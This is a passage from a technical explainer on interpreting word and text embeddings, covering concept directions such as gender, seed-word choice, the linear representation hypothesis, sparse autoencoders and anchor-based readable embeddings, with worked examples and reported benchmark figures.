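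A positive result shows that some directions differ from others, but not that they have a meaning people would recognise. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the test only allows for noise that is the same in every direction, so other noise could also produce a positive result. Their evidence for meaning is a comparison of examples. The top examples on one rotated axis were butterflies feeding on flowers, while the corresponding SVD axis mixed furniture with animals. They picked that axis by hand, but a randomly chosen one, whose top examples were screws, was also more coherent than its SVD counterpart.

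### At most as many axes as dimensions

Neither factor rotation nor ICA can return more axes than the embedding has dimensions, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge. If an embedding encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, the axes that look readable can therefore seem to cover everything in it, even though many other concepts are spread across those same axes.

ICA can also miss correlated concepts. Whitening makes all axes uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so if gender and occupation are correlated in the corpus, no two axes can match both exactly. Audits often look for this kind of association. ICA also cannot separate several concepts whose values follow a bell curve, because any weighted sum of them also follows a bell curve.

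The axes come without names. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024), in *Axis Tour*, note that the order of the axes is also arbitrary, and they choose each axis's sign by a convention. They arrange the axes of 300-dimensional GloVe so that neighbouring axes have similar meanings, and list the top words. An axis with "lawsuits", "lawsuit", "litigation", "suits" and "suit" is easy to name. Another has "camp", "prison", "buchenwald", "camps" and "inmates", and these five words aren't enough to tell whether it is about prisons in general or concentration camps in particular.

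For CLIP, Zhao and colleagues automate the naming by finding the text descriptions with the highest values on each axis, but the names can only be as good as the pool of descriptions. Either way, the axes are chosen before they are named, so an auditor looking for gender may find that no axis matches it. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) instead uses words already labelled for a concept to choose the rotation.

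## Concepts as directions and subspaces

An auditor usually knows which concept to look for, so they don't need names for all 300 axes. They can collect words that differ in the concept, such as "he" and "she", and find the direction in which their vectors differ. If $g$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the inner product $v\cdot g$ measures the concept for any word vector $v$, and the auditor can use it in place of a labeled column.

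Rotating an embedding doesn't change the order of words along a direction defined by other words, because the direction rotates with them. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) ranked occupations along the line from "he" to "she" in a word2vec embedding of news articles and in a GloVe embedding of web pages. The axes of the two embeddings are unrelated, but the rankings had a correlation of 0.81.

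### Five ways to find a direction

There are several methods for turning examples into a direction, and they can give different answers. Take six words in an embedding with two dimensions:

| Word | Rank | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 0 | −1 |
| king | 4 | 1 |
| queen | 4 | −1 |
| lord | 3 | 1 |
| lady | 1 | −1 |

"Lady" has a lower rank than "lord" because people also use it for any woman. The right answer is the gender axis, (0, 1).

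The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to subtract one word's vector from another's. Man − woman and king − queen both give (0, 2), which is exactly the right direction, but lord − lady gives (2, 2), which is 45 degrees off.

Averaging reduces the influence of any one pair. With $n$ male words $m_i$ and $n$ female words $f_i$, the mean difference is

$$g=\frac1n\sum_i m_i-\frac1n\sum_i f_i$$

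Here it comes to (0.67, 2), which is 18 degrees off.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the first principal component of the pair differences. If $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$, this is the unit vector that maximises

$$\sum_i (g\cdot d_i)^2$$

Squaring gives long differences more weight, and lord − lady is the longest, so the first principal component is 22.5 degrees off the gender axis. Pairing man with queen and king with woman leaves the mean difference unchanged but moves the component to 81 degrees from the gender axis, where it mostly reflects rank.

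A linear classifier learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w\cdot v+b$ is positive for male words and negative for female ones, and $w$ serves as the direction. A support vector machine (SVM), a common classifier, picks the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. In this example, its weight vector lies exactly along the gender axis, because rank does not help separate the groups. If the SVM were trained only on "lord" and "lady", its weight vector would be 45 degrees off that axis, as it is with subtraction.

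In *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, Dufter and Schütze introduce DensRay, which compares every labelled word with every other. It looks for a unit vector $q$ along which words from different groups are far apart and words from the same group are close together. With $d_{vw}$ for the difference between words $v$ and $w$, and two weights $\alpha$, it maximises $q^\top A\,q$, where

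$$A=\alpha_{\neq}\sum_{\text{different}}d_{vw}d_{vw}^\top-\alpha_{=}\sum_{\text{same}}d_{vw}d_{vw}^\top$$

The solution is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software computes directly. An earlier method, Densifier, has almost the same objective but adjusts its solution step by step, and its accuracy occasionally collapsed in tests.

Rotating the embedding with the eigenvectors of $A$ makes its first column record gender, but the other columns still have no readable meaning.

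In the six-word example, DensRay gives exactly the same direction as the mean difference. It can give a different one only when the group sizes or the weights are unequal. When both are equal, the variation within the groups cancels out and $A$ is a multiple of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the mean difference.

Dufter and Schütze compared the methods on eight tasks, each of which used a direction learned from some words to rank other words by sentiment or concreteness. The average rank correlation with the correct scores was 0.618 for the SVM, 0.581 for DensRay and 0.580 for Densifier. They were surprised that the SVM did best. This may be because, as in the six-word example, a classifier can ignore variation that doesn't separate the groups, while a difference of averages includes it.

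### How much depends on the seed words

The words that define a direction are called its seed words. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, Mary–John and daughter–son, and tested each pair alone. They asked people for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and checked whether each word was closer to the correct member of the pair. This worked for 92% of the words with she–he and 75% with Mary–John. For stereotyped words such as "sewing" and "football", the figures were 89% and 87% respectively.

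They give three reasons why the pair differences are not parallel. Each pair has its own associations, some words have other senses (a law can "grandfather" an old arrangement), and word counts from any finite corpus are partly random. Still, one direction explained most of the variance in the ten differences, while for random vectors the variance explained by each component declined gradually.

Random vectors are a weak baseline because real words share structure that has nothing to do with gender. Dev and Phillips (2019) also compared gendered pairs with pairs of random words in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 100,000 words from Wikipedia. They projected the whole vocabulary onto the space spanned by ten gendered differences, and the first singular value was almost twice the second. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value,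 so the first direction captures almost four times as much variance as the second. Pairs of random words showed no such drop, and pairs of one gendered and one random word showed a smaller one. This is good evidence that the embedding has one main gender direction.

Dev and Phillips then found the gender direction a second way, from the ten most common unambiguous female and male first names. Names have no natural opposites, so Dev and Phillips took the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. The cosine between this direction and the one from word pairs was 0.81, far higher than for random directions, but the two are 36 degrees apart. A published list of the most gendered occupations along the names direction has "scientist" under both female and male, so it contains at least one mistake.

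Names can also define a direction for concepts without word pairs, such as ethnicity. On a direction built from Hispanic and European-American names, "latino" and "hispanic" lie near the Hispanic end, but so do "drugs" and "illegal". This is evidence of prejudice in the corpus. An auditor can't use the direction as a neutral measure of ethnicity, because it includes whatever the corpus associates with the names.

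Dev derived directions for nationality and religion from lists of words such as "French" and "Catholic". Directions derived from eight words on a list had a cosine of only 0.56 with the full-list direction for nationality, and 0.72 for religion. Even these figures overstate the agreement, since the full lists include the eight words.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" fell on the female side of zero along their gender direction, though less far than "female" did. A gender direction is therefore better for comparing words than for deciding whether a single word is male or female.

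### Correcting seed words with human ratings

Many properties, such as danger or size, come in degrees, and people can rate them. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, used ratings of objects in categories such as animals, clothes and cities. Their starting point was the usual average of seed differences. For danger, the seeds were "safe", "harmless" and "calm" against "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening". They then looked for a direction $f$ such that

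$$e_i\cdot f\approx a\,y_i+b$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of word $i$, $y_i$ is its rating, and $a$ and $b$ set the scale.

The ratings alone were almost useless. A direction fitted to them matched every rating it was trained on, but so did a direction fitted after Erk and Apidianaki scrambled the ratings. With about 50 words and 300 dimensions, there is nearly always a direction that fits any set of numbers exactly. So even if a direction perfectly separates an auditor's own examples, that isn't evidence that it represents a concept unless it also works on other words.

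The best method combined the ratings with the seeds. It kept $f$ close to the seed direction and added the seed words to the data, giving them extreme ratings. For GloVe, the share of word pairs in the right order rose from 0.64 with seeds alone to 0.80. The gains were largest where seeds alone were least accurate. For example, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.78 for ranking sports by speed but stayed at 0.87 for ranking first names by gender.

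However, this measure favours the fitted directions. In a category of 50 words, ten serve as test words at a time, which gives 400 comparisons between a test word and a training word and only 45 between two test words. If the training words are already in the right order, placing every test word in the middle gets about three quarters of the 400 right. The typical squared error is more informative. Guessing the average for every word gives an error of about 1. The error for GloVe was 0.7, so the ratings did help, but for BERT it was 2.0, worse than guessing the average.

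### Restaurants without seed words

Dev faced a harder problem with an embedding of restaurants. The data were about six months of anonymised card transactions from an internship at Visa Research. Dev listed each customer's restaurants in the order visited, treating each list as a sentence and each restaurant as a word. A standard word embedding algorithm then gave every restaurant a vector of about 100 dimensions.

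The aim was to recommend restaurants, including to travelling customers. But people mostly eat near home, so restaurants in the same city share customers and end up close together in the embedding. Among places in the same city with similar numbers of visits, a restaurant's nearest neighbours tended to serve similar food, but this did not extend to other cities. Dev had to identify and remove the location direction to find similar restaurants in another city.

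Restaurants have no pairs equivalent to "he" and "she". Even a Starbucks in San Francisco has no exact counterpart in Manhattan. Dev therefore used the mean difference between two groups of restaurants, one from each city, and at first chose the restaurants at random. The resulting direction was little better than a random one. Dev attributes this to differences in price, popularity and cuisine between the groups, which also affected the average.

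The second attempt held those properties constant. Dev plotted each city's restaurants by price and number of transactions, and divided the plot repeatedly so that each block held roughly the same number of restaurants. Taking the same block in both cities made the two groups similar in price and popularity. Dev preferred blocks with fairly many transactions, because frequently visited restaurants have more stable vectors. Most restaurants had no cuisine label, so Dev controlled for cuisine by using only chains such as Taco Bell and McDonald's, which serve the same food everywhere.

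To test the result, Dev subtracted each vector's component along the direction and trained an SVM to tell the locations apart, using about 30,000 restaurants for training and 5,000 for testing. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Locations | Original | After removing the direction from random restaurants | After removing the direction from matched restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and Manhattan | 99.6 | 99.25 | 83.4 |
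| California and Texas | 98.7 | 99.03 | 86.9 |

Matching clearly made a difference. But if the two locations have about equal numbers of restaurants, guessing would be right half the time, so 83.4% means that most of the information about location remained. It is also a little puzzling that the random groups failed, because a large random sample should average out accidental differences in price or cuisine. Perhaps the groups were small, but Dev does not give their size.

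### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods return a direction even when the concept doesn't have one. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

For skip-gram, the hypothesis partly follows from the mathematics. Training fits the inner product of a word $w$ and a context $c$ to their PMI minus a constant. Subtracting the formula for "he" from the one for "she" gives

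$$w\cdot(c_{\text{she}}-c_{\text{he}})=\log\frac{\#(w,\text{she})}{\#(w,\text{he})}-\log\frac{\#(\text{she})}{\#(\text{he})}$$

If the fit is exact, the direction $c_{\text{she}}-c_{\text{he}}$ measures how much more often a word appears near "she" than near "he", compared with the average word. Any concept that amounts to appearing near some words more often than others has a direction of this kind. But real fits are not exact, and users normally discard the context vectors and take the difference between the word vectors instead.

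The argument for language models is less direct. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that neural networks consist largely of linear operations, which can easily manipulate a concept stored along a direction. According to Lee and colleagues, theorists have also shown that training to predict the next word favours linear structure in the last layer. But experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

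The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some of them this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, but considers directions a useful approximation for some concepts. The weak version has a lot of support, including from experiments on sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of cities. But Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can dismiss a counterexample as a feature that the weak version doesn't cover.

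Some researchers propose that every claim name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. Results can depend heavily on the data. GloVe reportedly solved 75% of the questions in one analogy test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. They would also treat whether a direction can be read and whether the model uses it as separate questions. An auditor could therefore report a gender direction for occupations in a particular GloVe embedding, rather than "the" gender direction.

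### Categories and cycles

Some concepts need more than one direction. Suppose an embedding places the words for three religions at equal distances from each other. If they are projected onto the direction from the first to the second, the third falls exactly halfway between them, where a word unrelated to religion might also fall. Preserving all three distances requires a plane, and $n$ equally distant categories need $n-1$ dimensions. In Dev's list of religious words, the second principal value was 0.71 times the first, compared with 0.57 for gender, and Dev used two directions for religion. Bolukbasi and colleagues also allow for multiple directions by keeping the first $k$ principal components rather than one.

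*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, projecting them onto the direction of Monday gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. This direction can identify Monday but can't distinguish the day after it from the day before. There is also no single direction for "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps add up to zero, so the mean difference is zero too.

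A classifier could still identify every day perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one point on the circle from the other six. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the general point that a concept may have no consistent direction even when a linear classifier can separate its values.

The weekday circle is disputed. When a weekday appears in ordinary text, its vector can fall between two days, as if it stood for a time between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether this happens because the surrounding text shifts the vectors for all the days together. It takes 32,799 passages that end in a weekday, replaces that word with each of the seven days in turn, and subtracts the average of the seven vectors to remove any shift they share.

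Lee and colleagues list other reported shapes, including spirals for numbers in addition problems and for the periodic table. These shapes still lie in a subspace, so linear methods can find the subspace even though no single direction describes the concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) therefore treats a concept that needs $k$ dimensions as compatible with linearity.

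### Concepts that depend on context

An auditor may miss a concept's direction because the model uses different categories from the auditor's. Lee and colleagues describe a language model trained on records of Othello, a board game for two players, black and white. Linear classifiers trained to tell from the model's vectors whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate. Classifiers trained to tell whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate in one of the middle layers. The player to move keeps changing, so black pieces belong to that player on one turn and to the opponent on the next.

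Studies can also use the same name for different concepts. Lee and colleagues note that one study of gender used pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another used sentences in which a reader might assume that a nurse is a woman. A direction that represents one of these concepts may not represent the other.

In models that give a word a different vector in each sentence, seed words have no fixed vectors to subtract. For ELMo, an early model of this kind, Dev averaged each word's vectors over a million sentences. The averages had a clear gender direction, with the second principal value 0.36 to 0.47 times the first, depending on the layer. But removing this direction from all layers reduced gendered conclusions no more than removing a random direction did. A direction that is clear in the averages may miss much of how the model handles gender within a sentence.

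### Correlated concepts

In the six-word example, the rank and gender axes are perpendicular. Suppose every male word is one rank higher than its female counterpart, so that man moves to (1, 1), king to (5, 1) and lord to (2, 1), while lady stays at (1, −1). The average difference between the male and female words now includes a difference in rank. The difference is (1, 2) for each pair, so adding this vector to "queen" gives "king".

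However, (1, 2) works badly for reading gender. Its inner products are −2 with "woman", 2 with "queen" and 3 with "man", so "queen" looks much closer to "man" than to "woman". An SVM would still use (0, 1), which gives −1 for both "woman" and "queen" and 1 for "man". But adding a multiple of (0, 1) to "queen" never gives "king", because the rank stays at 4. Changing a concept and reading it can therefore require different directions.

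Yao and colleagues treat difference vectors and classifier weights as different kinds of object. If a matrix $A$ transforms the embedding, a difference $g$ becomes $Ag$, but a classifier's weights $w$ must become $(A^{-1})^\top w$ to give the same scores. The two rules agree when $A$ is a rotation but not when it stretches the space. They also point out that the cosine between two directions depends on how the space is stretched, and a training objective with no penalty on vector length does not determine the stretching. Whether gender and rank are at right angles may therefore be a property of one trained embedding rather than of the corpus.

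Real embeddings do show this kind of overlap. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations on a line from "softball" to "football", two words with no gender in their definitions. "Receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations nearest the softball end, and "businessman" was near the football end. To measure how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender, they split each unit vector $w$ into a part along the gender direction and a remainder $w_\perp$, and computed

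$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

If two words have a similarity of 0.3 and both have a gender reading of 0.4, removing gender lowers their similarity to 0.17, so $\beta$ is 44%. For "softball" and "receptionist", $\beta$ was 67%. For "softball" and "pitcher", it was −1%, as expected for words connected through sport.

Overlap can come from the examples as well as from the embedding. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that properties that occur with a concept in a limited set of examples can contaminate its direction. Dev's matched restaurants are one remedy. Adding more examples helps only if they break the correlation, so a thousand pairs of high-ranking men and low-ranking women would still mix rank with gender.

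Some overlap between concept directions comes from the model itself, and choosing different examples will not remove it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studies models that confuse whether an argument is valid with whether its conclusion is believable. An auditor measuring either concept should also test items where the two differ, such as valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

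A cosine near zero is weaker evidence that two concepts are independent than it may seem. Lee and colleagues describe a theory in which concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions, if angles are measured with a suitable inner product. Critics replied that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. To show that an embedding separates two concepts, one would have to compare their cosine with the cosines of other pairs, including pairs that people would expect to overlap.

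## Longer sparse codes and axes named in advance

A direction measures one concept that somebody already has in mind, whereas the count table had a full list of named columns. Rotating an embedding can't restore that list if the embedding holds more concepts than it has dimensions. Some researchers instead make the vector long enough to give each concept its own entry, and others choose the names first and then work out a value for each. A common objection to both approaches is that readable vectors perform worse.

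### How a sparse code separates overlapping concepts

An ordinary embedding has a nonzero value in every dimension for every word. If one dimension recorded cuteness, "kitten" should have a high value there and "rat" a low one. But *Post-ACL notes on the interpretability of sparse word representations* points out that "cement" and "temperature" should have zero, because cuteness has nothing to do with them. A sparse code is zero in most dimensions, so a word has nonzero values only in the dimensions that apply to it.

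Sparse coding rebuilds each embedding $x$ from a few directions on a long list. The directions are the columns of a matrix $D$, and the code $z$ gives the amount of each. Training looks for the directions and codes that minimise

$$\|x-Dz\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises large or numerous entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Unlike independent component analysis, which returns at most one axis per dimension, this method allows any number of directions.

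Red, green and blue can again be directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The directions overlap and the plane has only two axes, but a code can still have three entries, one for each colour. Full red with 0.4 of green lies at the point (0.8, 0.35). Equal amounts of the three colours cancel out, so many codes rebuild this point exactly, including (1, 0.4, 0), (1.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (1.5, 0.9, 0.5), whose entries add up to 1.4, 2.0 and 2.9. If amounts can't be negative, the penalty is smallest for the first code, which is the correct one.

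The penalty also makes the entries too small. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best code is (0.9, 0.3, 0), and once $\lambda$ reaches 0.4 the green entry becomes zero. $\lambda$ therefore sets how faint a concept can be and still appear in the code.

Rotating the whole embedding does not affect the result, because rotating the directions in $D$ to match leaves every error and every code unchanged. The embedding's arbitrary axes are therefore no obstacle to this method.

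Sparse coding has to search for the best code separately for each item. A sparse autoencoder uses a formula instead:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$, either with the same penalty or with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest entries. The formula is fast but less accurate. With the three colour directions as its encoder weights and no offset, it is the threshold that removed the green from this mixture earlier. Other weights could do better on this mixture, but no single layer of this kind gives the right code for every mixture of two colours.

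### Sparse word vectors from 2012 to 2018

Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, trace this work to Murphy and colleagues, who in 2012 derived sparse word vectors with no negative values from word counts. Murphy and colleagues reasoned that a large vocabulary covers many topics and so needs many features, but each word needs only a few. They ruled out negative values because people are unlikely to remember a word by the features it lacks. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to finished embeddings. In 2018, SPINE used an autoencoder to turn, for example, 300 dimensions into 1,000.

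Şenel and colleagues tested two of these methods on their own GloVe vectors. Faruqui's 3,000-entry codes nearly matched GloVe on word similarity (an average correlation of 0.538 against 0.552), but their accuracy on analogies was only 55%, compared with 71% for GloVe. SPINE did far worse on both, with a correlation of 0.207 and an accuracy of 13%.

SPINE's result probably reflects the settings more than the method. Şenel and colleagues used it on 287,847 words, whereas its developers had reported results for 15,000. Guillot and colleagues used it to turn word2vec vectors for 58,687 words into vectors of 8,454 entries. The new vectors scored lower than the originals on one similarity test (0.65 versus 0.72) but higher on another test (0.60 versus 0.57).

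When people describe a word, they list about ten features. Guillot and colleagues therefore kept only the strongest entries in each vector and set the rest to zero. Similarity scores changed little until about 50 entries remained, but fell when only ten were kept. However, word2vec's scores also changed little when its vectors kept only 50 of their 300 dimensions, so stable scores after such a cut do not mean that a vector is readable.

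The top words on each dimension show the difference better. In word2vec, "insulin", "mint" and "oxygen" share the same strongest dimension, whose top words include "scalar", "tablespoon", "vesicular" and "dystrophy". SINr builds its dimensions from groups of words that often occur together, and "mint" has separate dimensions for cooking ("oregano", "diced"), guitars ("Gibson", "Ibanez") and coins ("minting", "hoards"). In SPINE, "mint" has one dimension with "onion", "basil", "yogurt" and "coriander", but another with "dial", "screams", "vibration" and "spadefoot".

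### Sparse autoencoders on search embeddings

Park and colleagues varied the number of active entries in their sparse autoencoder for passage embeddings, and measured how well search worked with the rebuilt embeddings and how coherent the entries were. For search, a query scored 1 point if the right passage came first, half a point if it came second and so on, and nothing if it came after tenth place. For coherence, they adapted the intrusion test. They showed a language model the nine passages that activate an entry most, plus a random one that doesn't activate it, and the model had to find the random one.

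| Active entries per passage | Search score | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.411 | – |
| 128 | 0.371 | 76.4% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 48 | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 32 | 0.328 | 85.9% |

Random guessing would find 10% of the intruders. Within this method, codes with fewer active entries are more coherent, and so easier to read, but they make search less accurate. They mostly affect the order of the top results. Even with 32 active entries, 96.4% of the right passages were among the first 1,000 results, compared with 98.6% for the original embedding.

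Park and colleagues also tested whether the labels explain the rankings. People saw a query, two passages and the labels of the active entries, and said which passage they thought the model ranked higher. They were right at least 90% of the time. In many cases they could have judged from the passages alone, but they were also right 92% of the time when the model had ranked an irrelevant passage above the relevant one, where their own judgement of relevance would have misled them. The labels therefore seem to carry information about how the model scores passages.

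One can also search with the code itself, without rebuilding the embedding. Each active entry is then treated like a word in an ordinary search index. With about 65 entries stored per passage, this method scored 0.368, twice the 0.183 of BM25, the standard formula for word matching. It can match a query about the "womb" to a passage about the "uterus" because both activate an entry for the anatomy of the uterus.

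In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained their autoencoders on general web text, objecting that Park and colleagues had trained and tested on the same collection. They also encoded the vectors that a search model computes for each token (a word or word fragment) before it combines them into one embedding. The code has 32,768 entries, of which 16 are active per token. They added up the codes of each document's tokens, took square roots, and applied BM25 to the results. The table shows average scores for the top ten results on BEIR, a collection of 15 search datasets.

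| Search model | Its own scoring | Sparse features with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

The sparse features do as well or better for Contriever and Nomic, which normally compare one embedding per text, but worse for GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token. This suggests that the gains come mainly from using the token vectors, which contain details that a single embedding loses. So the results don't show that one can make the final embedding readable without making retrieval worse. Clavié and colleagues also tuned BM25 to each dataset, although they found that this made little difference.

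They had a language model sort the features into types, checked 500 of them themselves, and agreed with the model every time. About a third of the features respond to a particular word, such as "bridge". A tenth respond to a narrow idea, such as buying, and the rest to a broad topic, such as the ancient world. An auditor looking for a precise concept may find only a feature for a broader topic that includes it.

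### Embeddings made from a language model's features

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) build a readable embedding directly. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, and apply an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features to its internal vectors. The embedding records the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the text. A language model labels each feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't.

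This helps most with searches for a property of a text rather than its subject. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the feature-based search returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. On six collections of texts, feature-based search generally matched or beat ordinary embeddings at this kind of search. It did best on texts similar to the chat logs used to train the autoencoder.

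Jiang and colleagues also use the features to look for unexpected patterns in a collection. In a set of online comments, features for offensive language often occurred with features for race, gender and religion. In part of the training data for Tulu 3, another language model, they found that answers to mathematics questions often included the sentence "I hope it is correct". They then confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to write this sentence, sometimes in answer to programming questions. When they asked a language model to find correlations in the same data, it missed this one.

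The method takes less compute than having a language model compare whole collections, but more than computing ordinary embeddings. The features are not designed to measure overall similarity between texts.

### Assigning concepts to dimensions during training

Sparse autoencoders produce the features first and the labels afterwards. Şenel and colleagues reversed the order. They took 300 groups of related words from Roget's Thesaurus, such as those for government, warfare and food, and assigned one group to each of GloVe's 300 dimensions. If word $i$ belongs to the group $F_l$ for dimension $l$, they add a cost that depends on the word's value $w_{i,l}$ in that dimension:

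$$k\sum_{l}\mathbb 1_{i\in F_l}\;g(w_{i,l}),\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12e^{-2x}& x<0.5\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{4e\,x}& x\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

The same applies to the context vectors. For example, "review" belongs to the judgment group, so the penalty is high when its value in the judgment dimension is low or negative, then falls and levels off as the value rises. With $k=0.1$, the original GloVe objective still dominates.

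Only 16,242 of the 287,847 words belong to any group. The other words also get high values in the dimensions that match their meaning, because GloVe gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. For example, "insurgency" and "mujahideen" have high values in the warfare dimension, though neither is on its word list.

Five people took an intrusion test with five words per question, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They found 28% of the intruders in ordinary GloVe and 71% in the aligned version. Alignment also raised the average correlation on 13 word similarity tests from 0.552 to 0.579 and left analogy accuracy at 71%. In classifying film reviews, the aligned vectors scored about 78%. Şenel and colleagues give two figures for ordinary GloVe on this task, 72.6% and 77.3%, so the gain is somewhere between one and six points.

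Infinitely many sets of axes satisfy GloVe's objective equally well, so the extra term can favour a set that matches the thesaurus without making the fit to the corpus much worse.

Doing the same thing after training works less well. When Şenel and colleagues replaced each finished vector with its inner products with the 300 group averages, the new columns were about as readable as the aligned ones, but the similarity score fell to 0.252. A classifier of film reviews still reached 77.3%, so the new vectors must have kept much of the information. The similarity score probably fell because the group averages overlap, so the new vectors repeatedly count what the groups share, which distorts the cosines.

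Unrelated words still rank high on some dimensions. The dimension for taste has "Kraków" and "Warsaw" near the top, because the thesaurus lists "polish" under taste and the corpus doesn't distinguish it from "Polish".

### Opposites, questions and anchor texts

POLAR (2020) gives trained word vectors new axes that run between opposites, such as "cold" and "hot". It writes each vector as a weighted sum of the differences between opposites, which avoids counting shared content twice. If there are more pairs of opposites than dimensions, many sets of weights fit, and POLAR uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. For red with 0.4 of green, that rule would give 0.53, −0.07 and −0.47 instead of 1, 0.4 and 0. Each axis has a clear name, but a word gets a nonzero value on nearly all of them.

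For whole texts, Benara and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4 write a long list of yes-or-no questions. A language model answers them for each text, and the answers are coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, use anchor texts instead. Starting from 6.8 million sentences, they repeatedly pick one far from those already chosen, until they have 200 or 500. A text's value in each dimension is its cosine similarity to one anchor, computed with an ordinary embedding model.

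Wang and colleagues compared these methods on judging similarity, searching, and grouping texts by subject. The anchor similarities in this table come from AnglE, an embedding model.

| Embedding | Dimensions | Similarity | Search | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE (unreadable) | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| Anchor texts | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| Anchor texts | 200 | 82.0 | 45.6 | 38.4 |
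| Questions, Benara and colleagues | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
| Questions, later version | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 |

Embeddings built from these questions are much less accurate than ordinary ones, especially in search. A yes-or-no answer can't express degrees, and thousands of general questions may not distinguish two documents on the same narrow subject. Search is a harsh test, though, because Benara and colleagues designed their questions for research on how the brain processes language.

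The anchor texts score much higher but are harder to interpret. In one example, a paper title about an antenna scores 0.69 and 0.66 against two anchors about antennas, and 0.39 and 0.34 against anchors about language processing and tutoring software. The title's topic is clear, but it isn't clear what the title shares with the last two anchors that would explain those scores. The names are readable, but an unreadable model still computes the similarities, and any bias in that model will affect them.

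Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is less explicit than an answer to a question. They tried splitting each similarity into separate scores for grammar, meaning, sentiment and logical inference, using a different model for each. The split version averaged 61.4 on three similarity tests, compared with 81.4 for the plain anchors.

### Reading an embedding through the output vocabulary

For an embedding taken from a language model, the model's vocabulary can serve as another list of names. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token a score. We can multiply a text embedding by the same matrix, and the highest-scoring tokens might describe the text.

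Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found that when a text embedding is multiplied by the model's unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring tokens mostly don't reflect the text's meaning. For a passage about reading a model's internal activations, the top tokens were words like "the", "a" and "in", or punctuation. Wu and colleagues traced these common tokens to the directions that the unembedding matrix stretches most and least, which are those with the largest and smallest singular values. After they removed these directions from the embeddings, the top tokens included "activations", "hidden" and "representations".

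The filtering that made the embeddings more readable also improved their performance. For a small Qwen model, the average score over 49 tasks rose from 50.1 to 54.6 with half the dimensions. Deleting a random half lowered the score, so shortening the vectors doesn't explain the gain.

But these tests used general language models without further training for embedding, so specialised models may benefit less. The top tokens still include fragments such as "ambre" and "eca". The token scores are also all computed from the same few hundred or few thousand numbers, so they can't vary independently.

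### Objections and replies

#### Information lost in reconstruction

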